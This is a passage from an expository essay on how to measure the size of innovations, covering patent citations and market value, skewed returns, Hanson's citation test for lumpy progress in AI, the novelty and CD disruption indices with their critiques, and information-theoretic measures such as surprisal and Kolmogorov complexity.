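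Simple patent counts were only weakly correlated with the gains, with coefficients from −0.28 to 0.13. When each patent was counted once, plus once for every citation it received, most of the correlations were between 0.5 and 0.75. The simple counts did follow research spending closely, with a correlation as high as 0.93. Citation counts are therefore closer to a measure of consequence than patent counts, which are closer to a measure of effort. The comparison uses only ten yearly observations, though they cover nearly the whole period in which the technology changed quickly.

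The fit improved further when Trajtenberg gave heavily cited patents extra weight by raising each patent's citations to a power. The best exponent was 1.3 for the gain to a typical buyer and 1.1 for the gain to all buyers. With an exponent of 1.3, a patent with 72 citations counts about 12 times as much as one with 10, rather than about 7 times. So value is probably more concentrated in a few patents than citations are.

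The scanner figures also show that research effort can be a poor guide to an innovation's benefits. By the end of 1974, firms had done about 8% of their research spending up to 1982, but the scanners on the market by then account for 46% of the total gain over the decade. Research spending peaked in 1976 and patenting in 1977, after most of the improvement that hospitals cared about. The manufacturers as a group made no net profit, so a measure based on their earnings would have put the size of the CT scanner at about zero.

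For most technologies nobody has estimated the benefit to buyers, so economists use the stock market. Hall and colleagues studied 4,864 American manufacturing firms to explain differences in Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets. They used the ratios of research spending to assets, patents to research spending, and citations to patents. One more citation per patent went with a market value about 3% higher, and firms whose patents averaged 20 or more citations were worth 54% more. Investors seem to have recognised good patents early, because market value in a given year was more closely related to future citations than to those already received.

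That method values a firm's whole collection of patents. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) estimates the value of individual patents. The US Patent Office issues patents on Tuesdays, so the paper measures how the owner's share price moved, relative to the market, from the Tuesday of the grant to that Thursday, for 1.8 million patents granted between 1926 and 2010. Investors often knew about an application beforehand, so the share price already included some chance of approval. Because the office approved about 56% of applications, the price reaction reflects only the remaining 44% of the patent's value, and the calculation multiplies it by 2.27 to recover the full value.

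The median estimated patent value was $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, and the mean was $10.4 million. One more citation was associated with a value between 0.1% and 3.2% higher, depending on what else the calculation held constant. Across all patents of the same year and technology, doubling one plus the number of citations was associated with a value about 13% higher. Among patents that the same firm received in the same year, the difference was only 0.3%. Most of the relationship between citations and share prices therefore comes from differences between firms, and the two measures are barely related when comparing a firm's own patents.

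Kogan and colleagues estimate that a patent explains only about 1.5% of the movement in the firm's share price over the three days starting with its grant, so they rely on assumptions about how patent values and noise are distributed to infer its value from that movement. When a firm receives several patents on the same Tuesday, they split the value equally among them. They also concede that their average patent value looks high, since about two thirds of the European inventors in a survey thought the owner would have sold the patent for less than €1 million.

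Some of the disagreement between citations and market values is real, because a patent can be worth a lot without being much of an advance. Amazon's shares rose 34%, adding $900 million to its value, in the two days after it received a patent in 2001 on using shopping carts to generate recommendations. IBM received a patent the same year on a system for reserving an aeroplane toilet. It collected 21 citations, which put it in the top fifth of its year, but IBM's share price did not rise and the company later let the patent lapse. A patent's private value also includes business that the owner takes from rivals. Kogan and colleagues found that firms grew more slowly after their competitors received valuable patents, but found no such effect when they measured the competitors' patents by citations.

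Surveys of patent owners also support the link between citations and value. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, collected value estimates for 964 inventions and found that the more valuable ones had more citations. They estimated that one extra citation corresponds to more than $1 million in value, whereas the stock-market estimates range from $15,000 to $500,000. Citations evidently carry information about value, but nobody has found a stable dollar value per citation.

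### A few patents hold most of the value

Nearly half of the CT patents never received a citation from another CT patent. The most cited tenth received 54% of all the citations, and the very first patent alone received 72 of 901. Money is more unequal still. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, report that the top tenth of innovations captured between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the data set. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the details:

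| Innovations | Number in sample | Share of value in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Patents licensed by six US universities, 1991–94 | 350 to 466 a year | 92–93% |
| German patents kept in force for the full term | 772 | 88% |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% |
| Start-ups with venture capital, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% |

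Scherer and colleagues note that patents cover the narrowest pieces of technology and are the most unequal in value, and that several patents often protect one drug. The choice of unit therefore affects the result, much as it did for the improvements to the Arimaa program. These figures are also shares of money, so they aren't comparable with log shares such as the Transformer's 72%.

Economists describe the far end of such distributions with a tail index. If the index is *a*, the chance that an innovation exceeds a size *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*<sup>*a*</sup>, so a lower index means that very large innovations are more common. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated an index of about 0.7 for the money that patents earn and between 3 and 5 for their citations. With an index of 0.7, one in five of the innovations above any high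 threshold is more than ten times the threshold, compared with one in 10,000 for an index of 4.

If value were simply a power of citations, the exponent would be the ratio of the two tail indices, between about 4 and 7, far more than the 1.3 that fitted the CT scanners. The samples differ, and luck unrelated to citations could also lengthen the tail of market values. Still, a researcher who used citations to measure value would badly underestimate how much the largest innovations matter.

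If the index is below 1, the theoretical average is infinite. The average of a real sample then does not settle as the sample grows, because sooner or later an extremely large new value raises it. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that a government cannot remove the risk by funding many projects, and should not judge a programme by its number of failures.

Unequal value does not prove that the ideas were unequal. Scherer and colleagues tracked a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each of 53 high-technology companies that went public in the mid-1980s. By 1995 the investment in Adobe was worth $77,565, while most of the others had grown little. The companies' values had changed almost at random from month to month, and many successive random multiplications produce a very unequal distribution even from equal starts.

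Chance after launch is probably not the whole explanation. In the same paper, a simulation gave projects equal potential and made them pass three hurdles (technical success, launch and profit), with odds taken from a study of real firms. The top tenth earned only 24% of the profits. The paper's more detailed simulations fitted best when the opportunities were unequal from the start.

### Hanson's citation test

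In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to settle the dispute over whether progress in AI is unusually lumpy. He argued that bigger advances gain more citations, so a field that moves in large steps should have an unusually unequal distribution of citations. Because these distributions look very similar across other fields, machine learning should stand out if its progress is different, even if the difference arose only in the previous five years. He expected it not to stand out much.

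Radicchi and colleagues rescaled the citation counts in 14 fields, from tropical medicine to nuclear physics, and found that the distributions fell on almost the same curve. The curve was roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the rescaled counts follow a bell curve, in this case with a variance of 1.3. With that variance, the top tenth of papers receives about 44% of the citations. Cybernetics, the only computing field in the sample, also had a variance of 1.3 for papers published in 1999, but those papers long predate the recent growth of machine learning.

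In *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011), Waltman, van Eck and van Raan repeated the exercise with 184 fields and about 750,000 papers. They found that 10% of all papers scored above 2.36 times the average, then calculated the share of papers in each field that did so. If every field followed the same curve, chance alone would put about 13 fields outside the range of 9% to 11%, but 55 fell outside it. The shares ran from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. The differences were also fairly stable, since fields that deviated in 1999 had mostly deviated in the same direction in 1994.

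Much of the disagreement comes from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues left out. About two thirds of the papers in petroleum engineering had no citations after ten years, while almost every paper in the behavioural sciences had some. Without the uncited papers, the number of deviating fields fell to 23 of 176, against an expected 14. So the universal curve is a good approximation only when uncited papers are excluded. Waltman and colleagues add that the remaining differences may be real, because some fields may owe more of their impact to a few papers, as Hanson's test assumes.

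However, the share of papers cited more than 2.36 times the average would be a bad gauge for the test. Suppose one paper in a hundred receives 10,000 citations and the others receive 10 each. The average is about 110, so only 1% of papers exceed the threshold, far below the usual 10%. A field dominated by a single breakthrough could therefore look less unequal than an ordinary one. The share of all citations that goes to the top paper, or to the top 1%, would be a better gauge.

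The most serious objection is one that Hanson added to his own post a few days later. The number of citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field and not on how big it is. Every field has a best paper, a second-best and so on, so every field would then have the same curve however lumpy its progress was. In this invented example, two fields each make five advances:

| Rank | Gain in the steady field | Gain in the lumpy field | Citations in either field |
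|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 100 times | 60 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 25 |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 4 |
| 5 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1 |

The largest step makes up 32% of the progress (measured in log shares) in the steady field and 84% in the lumpy one, but it receives 60% of the citations in both. If citations work like this, the test cannot detect a lumpy field.

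Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields differ greatly in lumpiness before he took it seriously. But there are reasons to expect something close to it. A paper cites a new method once, whether it depends heavily on the method or mentions it in passing. An advance that improves results a hundred times as much as another cannot receive a hundred times the citations if the field publishes too few papers. The Silverberg and Verspagen estimates also support this, because the distribution of citations has a much thinner tail than the distribution of monetary value. However, a pure rank rule would make every field's citation curve identical, and Waltman and colleagues found lasting differences. Citations probably compress differences in size heavily, which would make a lumpy field hard but not impossible to distinguish.

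The shape of the curve may also come from citing habits. The research Hanson quotes explains it with a model in which papers with more citations are more likely to receive new ones. A small early lead then grows, as it did for the technology companies. The model also gives each paper a "fitness", its appeal to other researchers, which might reflect the size of the advance. A reader on Overcoming Bias suggested more simply that the curves look alike because nearly all citations come from the same kind of institution, the university.

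Other readers objected that companies keep their most important software secret, so nobody can cite it. Hanson answered that people who call progress in machine learning lumpy base the claim on published results, and that those results are enough for the test. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero, but it doesn't help a forecaster who worries about a discovery that one company makes and never publishes.

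Citation counts take several years to become reliable. When Waltman and colleagues counted citations for three years after publication instead of ten, the fields differed much more from one another. At five years they were nearly as alike as at ten. Machine-learning papers from 2025 or 2026 are still too recent for reliable counts, so an unusual curve for them would be weak evidence of lumpiness. An ordinary curve would be weak evidence against it because of the rank problem.

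Hanson also asked whether the value of patents is more unequal in computing than elsewhere, which would address the question more directly. The share-price estimates of Kogan and colleagues cover enough technologies for this comparison, but they would hide a single large advance whenever its owner received other patents on the same day. The share of value held by the top tenth varies between the samples of Scherer and colleagues, but so do the units, from a licensed patent to a whole company. The differences therefore don't show that some fields are lumpier than others.

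Newer work on exceptional inventions often replaces citation counts with percentiles. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues, 2026) does this for American patents from 1982 to 2015. Percentiles make patents on very different scales comparable, but they have the same distribution in every field, which is the situation in Hanson's caveat. The paper also argues that citations measure how strong an invention's influence was but not what kind it was, so its measure adds scores for novelty and for breaking with earlier work. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA, stands out for its impact and its break with the past, but not for its novelty.

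## What do novelty and disruption scores measure?

Researchers have tried to measure whether an idea was unusual with novelty scores, and whether it replaced anything with disruption scores. Novelty scores depend on the earlier sources that a paper combines, and disruption scores depend on whether later papers go on citing those sources. Both use the same records as citation counts, which do not show either property.

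### Unusual combinations of sources

Many new ideas combine things that nobody had combined before, so an odd mixture of sources in a reference list may be a sign of originality. Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, turned this into a measure and applied it to 17.9 million papers. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in the papers' reference lists. Then they shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same, and counted again. A pair's z-score is its real count minus its average shuffled count, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. If two journals appear together 20 times but average 50 after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 10, the z-score is −3 and the pair is unusual.

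A paper with 30 references has hundreds of pairs of references. Uzzi and colleagues used the median z-score to measure how conventional the paper was overall, and the 10th-percentile score to measure how unusual its most unusual pairs were. Papers that combined very conventional sources with a few unusual pairs were twice as likely as other papers to become highly cited.

*Bias Against Novelty in Science*, by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017), used a stricter condition. A paper scored only for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and it scored higher when the two journals had little in common. Among research articles from 2001, the highly novel ones were more likely than others to reach the top 1% by citations in the long run. They were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, so a funder who counts citations after three years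 would undervalue them.

New combinations are common, however, and most don't lead to unusually influential papers. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 34 million papers using the research topics that a database had assigned to them. More than a quarter of the papers linked two topics for the first time, but most of these were no more likely than papers without a new link to reach the top 1% by citations. The exceptions were the 0.84% of papers whose new link completed a ring of four topics. For example, if earlier work connects topic A to B, B to C, and C to D, a paper that links A to D completes a ring, provided nobody has yet linked A to C or B to D. Such papers were 57% more likely to reach the top 1% than papers with no new link, although they received fewer citations in their first five years.

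One example is the Penn Treebank of 1993, a large collection of English sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. Earlier research had connected statistical language tagging to large annotated collections only through two intermediate topics. The Treebank paper connected them directly and helped start the data-driven study of language by computer.

Another way to tell which unusual papers are valuable is to wait and see whether the rest of science follows them. Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026), in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, use a statistical model to estimate how probable a paper's combination of journals or keywords was when the paper appeared, and how probable it became later. A paper is "prescient" if the combination was very improbable at first and later became routine. This comes close to what people mean by being ahead of one's time,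 but it lacks the main practical advantage of a novelty score, which can be calculated from a paper's references on the day of publication.

Among citation-based measures, combination scores come closest to measuring how improbable an idea is. Their weakness is that they depend on where the idea's sources were published. A surprising argument that cites only its field's standard journals scores as conventional, and an author can make a dull paper look more novel by adding a reference from a distant field.

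### How the CD index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith (2017) introduced the CD index, short for consolidation–disruption, in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*. They designed it for patents, and others soon applied it to papers. The item under study is the focal paper. The researcher collects every later paper that cites it or at least one of its references within a fixed period, usually five years, and sorts them into three groups:

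- nᵢ papers cite the focal paper but none of its references.
- nⱼ papers cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- nₖ papers cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The index is then

CD = (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ).

Pasin and Sixt (2023), in *Dimensions*, describe the same calculation as an average in which each later paper counts as 1, −1 or 0, depending on its group. The reasoning is that if later authors cite a paper without citing the work it drew on, it has probably made that older work unnecessary. A score of 1 means that every later paper cited the focal paper but none of its sources, and a score of −1 means that every later paper cited both, so the focal paper consolidated the earlier work.

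The table gives an invented example and four variations on it.

| Situation | nᵢ | nⱼ | nₖ | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper with moderately popular references | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.20 |
| The same paper, but its references are very popular | 60 | 20 | 920 | 0.04 |
| The same paper, but the database has lost its reference list | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same paper, but ten later papers have lost their links to its references | 70 | 10 | 120 | 0.30 |
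| An obscure paper that only three later papers cite | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The first four rows describe the same paper, cited by the same 80 later papers, 60 of which cite none of its sources. Yet the score ranges from almost zero to the maximum.

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) rewrites the disruption index as a product of two factors. The first, (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ), depends only on the papers that cite the focal paper, and equals 0.5 in both rows. The second is 1 ÷ (1 + R), where R is nₖ ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ). R rises from 1.5 in the first row to 11.5 in the second, so the index falls from 0.2 to 0.04. R has no upper limit, and citing a single very famous work can push a paper's index to nearly zero.

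Most real scores are close to zero. Pasin and Sixt calculated them for 38.6 million journal articles with at least ten references. The mean was 0.00, half of the articles scored between about −0.01 and 0.00, and only one in twenty scored above 0.03. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored much higher, at 0.52 or 0.60 depending on the database.

Other famous papers have clearly negative scores. David Baltimore's 1970 paper, which showed that some viruses copy RNA into DNA, scores between −0.44 and −0.55. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which gave physicists and chemists a practical way to calculate the behaviour of electrons in matter, scores between −0.22 and −0.29. Both contributed to Nobel prizes. A negative score means only that later authors kept citing the work a paper built on, so even a large advance can have one.

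### Has science become less disruptive?

In a 2023 Nature paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that the average score fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to near zero in every broad field. The 2023 paper concluded that papers and patents were increasingly unlikely to break with the past, and that changes in citation practice probably did not explain the trend. The finding reached US Congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

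One explanation is that old database records are incomplete. If a record has no references, nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, so one later citation is enough to give the item a score of exactly 1, as in the third row of the table. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in the 2023 data. A fault in the plotting software had dropped them from the score distribution charts, but the averages still included them. These items were more common in the early years, and when Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

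They then took 100 papers and 100 patents that had no recorded references in the databases they could open, and checked the original documents. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did have references. They also shuffled the citations at random, which should destroy any real pattern of disruption, and found that the average score still fell over time.

In Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, the original team gave three main answers:

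- Their critics had used SciSciNet, an open database with about three times as many items without references as the Web of Science, the closed database behind the original result. At least a fifth of the critics' sample was not research at all. It included millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books.
- Of the 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in the Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.
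- When Park and colleagues ran the critics' own statistical model on the original data, with an adjustment for missing references, the predicted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

The first two answers weaken the evidence that the original database was faulty, but the averages still depend heavily on papers that score exactly 1. These make up 4.3% of the original Web of Science papers, so they alone contribute 0.043 to the average. Park and colleagues give the average for all papers as 0.040. The other 96% therefore averaged roughly zero, and a chart of the yearly average largely shows the share of papers that scored 1.

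Park and colleagues also excluded papers without references and converted the scores to percentiles. They found a fall of 15.5 points, which is larger than the growth of international collaboration on the same scale. Petersen and colleagues object to using percentiles for this index because so many papers have nearly the same score. By Pasin and Sixt's figures, a change of 0.01 can move a paper past a quarter of all others. The percentile result shows that the ranking shifted, but a very small change in how people cite can cause such a shift.

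Petersen and colleagues think the main cause of the decline is longer reference lists, which they call citation inflation. An average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. A paper that cites more works is more likely to cite one of the focal paper's references without citing the focal paper itself. This raises nₖ and pushes scores towards zero even if science has not changed. To test this, they simulated citation networks with and without growing reference lists, and compared two formats of the journal PNAS that differed mainly in length. After adjusting for these effects in 7.8 million articles, they found that disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015, by an amount they consider too small to matter for policy.

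One fix is to leave nₖ out of the formula. Park and colleagues did this and still found a decline, while scores from randomly shuffled networks stayed flat. Petersen and colleagues reply that this version is also biased, though less so, because authors increasingly cite themselves and their own journals, which raises nⱼ. This is harder to resolve with citation data, because citing more generously looks the same in the records as building on older work.

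Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, traced much of the decline in patents' disruption scores to references that were missing because the dataset left out patents from before its starting date. According to Petersen and colleagues, restoring those references greatly reduced the decline, and disruptiveness rose in several computing-related fields.

Nature published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, three years after the critics submitted their comment. The published title says that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline, which is milder than the preprint's title. In a statement from VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, Vincent Ginis said that nearly all of the reported decline disappeared after correction, but that this did not mean science was becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, counted more than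 100 independent studies that found a decline. Many of them use citations and so may share the same bias. Studies that use other evidence, such as how often new firms displace old ones, are more useful, although displacing a firm is a different kind of disruption from replacing a paper.

### Rankings that look wrong

A measure may also fail by giving an answer that almost nobody believes. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (Rutzer, Filimonovic and colleagues, 2026) calculated the average CD index of American patents by the inventor's country. The United States ranked behind Japan, South Korea, China and every major European country.

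Most researchers use only citations recorded by the US Patent and Trademark Office. Inventors and examiners tend to cite patents from their own country, so these records omit many of the links between a foreign invention and its foreign predecessors. A later patent that built on both the focal patent and its predecessors then seems to build on the focal patent alone, as in the fourth row of the table. Each such error moves one patent from nⱼ to nᵢ, which raises the numerator by two and leaves the denominator unchanged.

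Rutzer and colleagues added citations from patent offices around the world for the same inventions. The advantage of foreign inventors over American ones then shrank by between 64% and 148% of the average American score, depending on the country. This change in data alone moved American patents ahead of those of every major European country in disruptiveness, and it greatly reduced the lead of the Asian countries.

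Disruption scores gave an even stranger ranking of countries for papers. A 2026 analysis in *Science* by Haochuan Cui and colleagues found that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age and that countries with younger researchers produce more of it. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) went back to the data and labelled the countries left unnamed in the published chart. Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the highest shares of papers with a positive disruption score. India ranked 26th and China 66th.

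Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems may cite differently, for example by replacing international references with local ones. They also point out that a paper with only three later citing papers can score 0.33, as in the last row of the table. More broadly, they argue that there is no accepted theory of why scientists cite what they cite, so a change in citations shouldn't be read as a change in ideas until someone shows that it reflects one. If the index isn't valid for Iraq, its defenders have to explain how they know it is valid elsewhere.

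The argument is strong against average scores and against counting every positive score as disruptive, because most papers have few citations and their scores are mostly noise. It is weaker against using the index on a heavily cited paper with a complete record. If 5,000 later papers cite a method and nearly all of them cite none of its predecessors, the field has changed, even if partly because of fashion.

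Conclusions also depend on which version of the index researchers choose. *Senior Scientists' Disruptive Results "Last Longer"* (2026), a Chinese news report by Wang Fang, describes a PNAS study of October 2026 that covered about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than 40 years. Like Cui's, the study found that highly disruptive papers become rarer as researchers age. When it counted only disruptive papers that later work did not displace, the chance of producing one rose from about 1% early in a career to 2.2% after 40 years. Sam Arts, an economist at KU Leuven, warned that a paper's survival in a citation network is not the same as the lasting influence of its ideas.

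### Comparison with expert judgement

A natural way to check the index is to see whether work that experts consider important gets unusual scores. Park and colleagues report that Nobel-winning papers average 0.131, against 0.040 for all papers, and that 37 landmark patents average 0.270, against 0.123 for all patents. The differences are in the expected direction but small on a scale that runs to 1, and age may explain part of them. Prizes often go to older work, whose shorter reference lists and less complete records raise the score.

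Lutz Bornmann and Alexander Tekles (2021) made a more careful comparison, using papers that the editors of Physical Review Letters had chosen as milestones. The scores were related to the editors' choices, but one variant did better than the original index. It counts a later paper towards nⱼ only if that paper cites at least five of the focal paper's references. This variant also did slightly better in an earlier study by Bornmann and colleagues, which used expert ratings of about 120,000 mostly biomedical papers. Its advantage is plausible, because sharing one famous reference is weak evidence that a later paper builds on the older work.

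The index may also miss many breakthroughs because they need not displace earlier work. Larrègue and Gingras cite research by Mignon Wuestman and colleagues (2020), who found that most scientific breakthroughs answer an existing question and fit the current literature. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a study by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that high scores in the social sciences usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields that ignore one another.

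Some researchers have combined the CD index with other measures so that an obscure paper can't count as a breakthrough. Funk and Owen-Smith multiplied it by the number of citations. The citation count then dominates, so a very heavily cited patent with a CD score near zero can look extremely disruptive. Ashouri and colleagues combine their percentiles for impact, novelty and disruptiveness with a generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable setting. At one setting it gives the ordinary average, so strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another. At one extreme it gives the lowest of the three values.

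The setting was chosen because it best picked out patents by members of the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. It is the most extreme setting, which scores an invention by the lowest of its three percentiles. An invention at the 99th percentile for impact and disruptiveness but the 50th for novelty gets 50, not the average of 83. This fits the idea that a paradigm shift needs all three qualities, but it has the awkward result that the polymerase chain reaction patent is scored only on novelty, its weak point. Hall of fame membership also reflects fame as much as originality.

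In an interview quoted in Curry (2026, *Meta Morsels 3*), Funk himself called citations useful for some things but "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", meaning ideas and knowledge.

### What the scores show about AI papers

AI is one of the few fields where disruptiveness has risen. Park and colleagues use this as evidence that the general decline is not purely mechanical. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied several hundred thousand papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 and found that CD scores rose sharply after 2010.

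They also found that papers from company teams had a disruption score 42% higher on average than papers from university teams. University papers scored higher on novelty, measured by unusual combinations of sources. In 2020 the median university paper was 2.8 times as atypical as the median company paper. The two scores therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether companies or universities make the bigger innovations in AI.

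Liang and colleagues suggest that companies tend to propose new neural network designs that make earlier ones outdated. The contrast also fits a wider pattern, mentioned by Kedrick and colleagues, that atypical papers tend to be less disruptive. A paper that borrows from several distant fields is unlikely to replace any one of its sources.

Disruption in AI could be rising because the field is moving in larger steps, or because it is growing so quickly that it is full of newcomers, who may cite the latest method without reading what it replaced. The score also depends on whether a method displaces its predecessors, not on how much better it is. If everyone switches to a training method that is 2% more efficient and stops citing the old one, the new method's paper can score as high as the paper for a method that is fifty times more efficient. Twenty small improvements, each replacing the last,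 could therefore produce twenty highly disruptive papers. A very large advance could score below zero if its users still cite its foundations.

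## Can the size of an innovation be counted in bits?

Novelty and disruption scores depend on reference lists, and authors choose references for many reasons. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and codes that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to score an idea by its content instead. If an innovation is big because hardly anyone would have thought of it, its size could be measured by its improbability, in bits.

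### Surprisal and description length

The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits, and a certain event has none. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. If an invention needed two independent insights, one with a chance of 1 in 8 (3 bits) and the other with a chance of 1 in 128 (7 bits), the chance of having both was 1 in 1,024 (10 bits).

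Nobody has a table of the probabilities of every possible idea, but we can infer probabilities from a code. An efficient code gives likely things short labels and unlikely things long ones, and Shannon showed that the best label for an event of probability p is about −log₂ p bits long. Description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a given code, can therefore be used in place of surprisal. The size of an inventive step would be the number of bits needed to describe the new idea to someone who already knows the prior art.

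The adjustable pedal from the *KSR* case illustrates this, using invented numbers. Suppose an engineer has a file of 1,024 earlier pedal designs. It takes 10 bits to pick out Asano's pedal, another 10 to pick out the '936 patent's sensor, and 3 to choose the fixed pivot from eight possible mounting places, for a total of 23 bits. If the file instead holds a million patents from every industry, each pick takes about 20 bits and the total rises to 43. With the original file, a designer whose firm already makes Asano's pedal needs 13 bits.

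In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and others defined what is now called the Kolmogorov complexity of an object, the length of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print it and stop. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about a million bits long. Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the object when the computer already has some other material. The natural definition of the size of an inventive step is the conditional complexity of the new idea given the prior art.

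This definition meets several of the conditions for a usable measure. It has a unit and an explicit baseline. The sizes of successive steps also add up to the complexity of the whole series, apart from a small correction, so splitting AlphaGo Zero into three papers would hardly change the total.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. File-compression software gives only an upper limit, because a shorter description may exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that the definition still turns vague intuitions about patterns into theorems. It has also inspired practical work, such as judging the similarity of two DNA sequences by how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones. One could compare a new paper with an archive of older papers in the same way.

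### Random noise scores highest

A thousand letters and spaces chosen at random carry about 4,750 bits. A good language model can encode the same length of ordinary scientific prose in well under 1,000 bits, so counting bits would rank random text as a far bigger innovation than any real paper of the same length. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, concludes that this kind of information measures randomness rather than organisation. Much of the information in a genome, for example, records accidents of evolution that could just as easily have turned out differently.

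One reply is to count only how rare success is. If one in 1,024 possible designs stops a pedal's wires from chafing, finding that design scores 10 bits, however long its description is. Gibberish scores zero because it does not work. This measure fits inventions well, but it requires a list of the possible designs and a test of each. One way to estimate the odds without such a list is to measure how often a language model trained only on the prior art comes up with the idea.

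Another reply measures the effect on an observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who gives each hypothesis M a probability P(M) and revises it to P(M|D) after seeing the data D. The Bayesian surprise is

S = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [P(M|D) ÷ P(M)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. It is zero if the data leave every probability unchanged. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", the amount by which a single hypothesis becomes twice as probable.

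The discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers met with much scepticism at first. Suppose a doctor gave the bacterial explanation a 1% chance and the evidence raised it to 99%. The Bayesian surprise for this doctor is 6.5 bits. For a colleague who went from 50% to 99%, it is 0.9 bits. The size of the discovery thus depends on whose beliefs are the baseline, and a field's consensus would be the obvious choice.

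Television static shows the difference between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. On a screen of 640 by 480 pixels, every frame of black and white static carries 307,200 bits of surprisal, even the hundredth. The viewer's beliefs change when the static appears, but after a few frames the viewer expects more of it, and the Bayesian surprise falls to almost nothing. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the snow-screen paradox.

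Itti and Baldi tested their definition on eye movements. Eight people watched clips from a set of 50 while a device tracked where they looked, and a program computed how surprising each part of the picture was. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places that were more surprising than average. The share rose to 84% when all four viewers of a clip looked at the same spot. Surprise predicted gaze about 60% better than local entropy, which is high wherever a patch of the picture is disorderly. These results are about patches of video, not ideas, but they suggest that people notice what changes their expectations more than they notice disorder.

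*Novelty or Surprise?* leaves open whether this is the only or the best Bayesian account of surprise. A more basic difficulty for innovations is that Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero, and a hypothesis nobody has thought of has not been assigned a probability at all. Bayesian surprise therefore suits evidence that settles a known question, such as the cause of ulcers, better than inventions nobody had considered.

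### Short ideas and long searches

A short idea can also have large effects. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft found that they could train neural networks with more than a hundred layers if each block of layers added its input to its output, a change of about one line of code. Measured by description length, this idea would rank below a long, complicated procedure that nobody uses. Part of this objection applies equally to patent law's test, since an idea's improbability doesn't determine how much effect it has.

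But short ideas are also a puzzle for anyone who equates description length with improbability. There are about a million 20-bit descriptions. If each takes a second to test, a computer can try them all in 12 days, so a good 20-bit idea should not stay undiscovered for long. If each takes a week and the researchers have one computer, the search takes 20,000 years. The time needed to find an idea therefore depends on how long each candidate takes to test, as well as on the number of bits.

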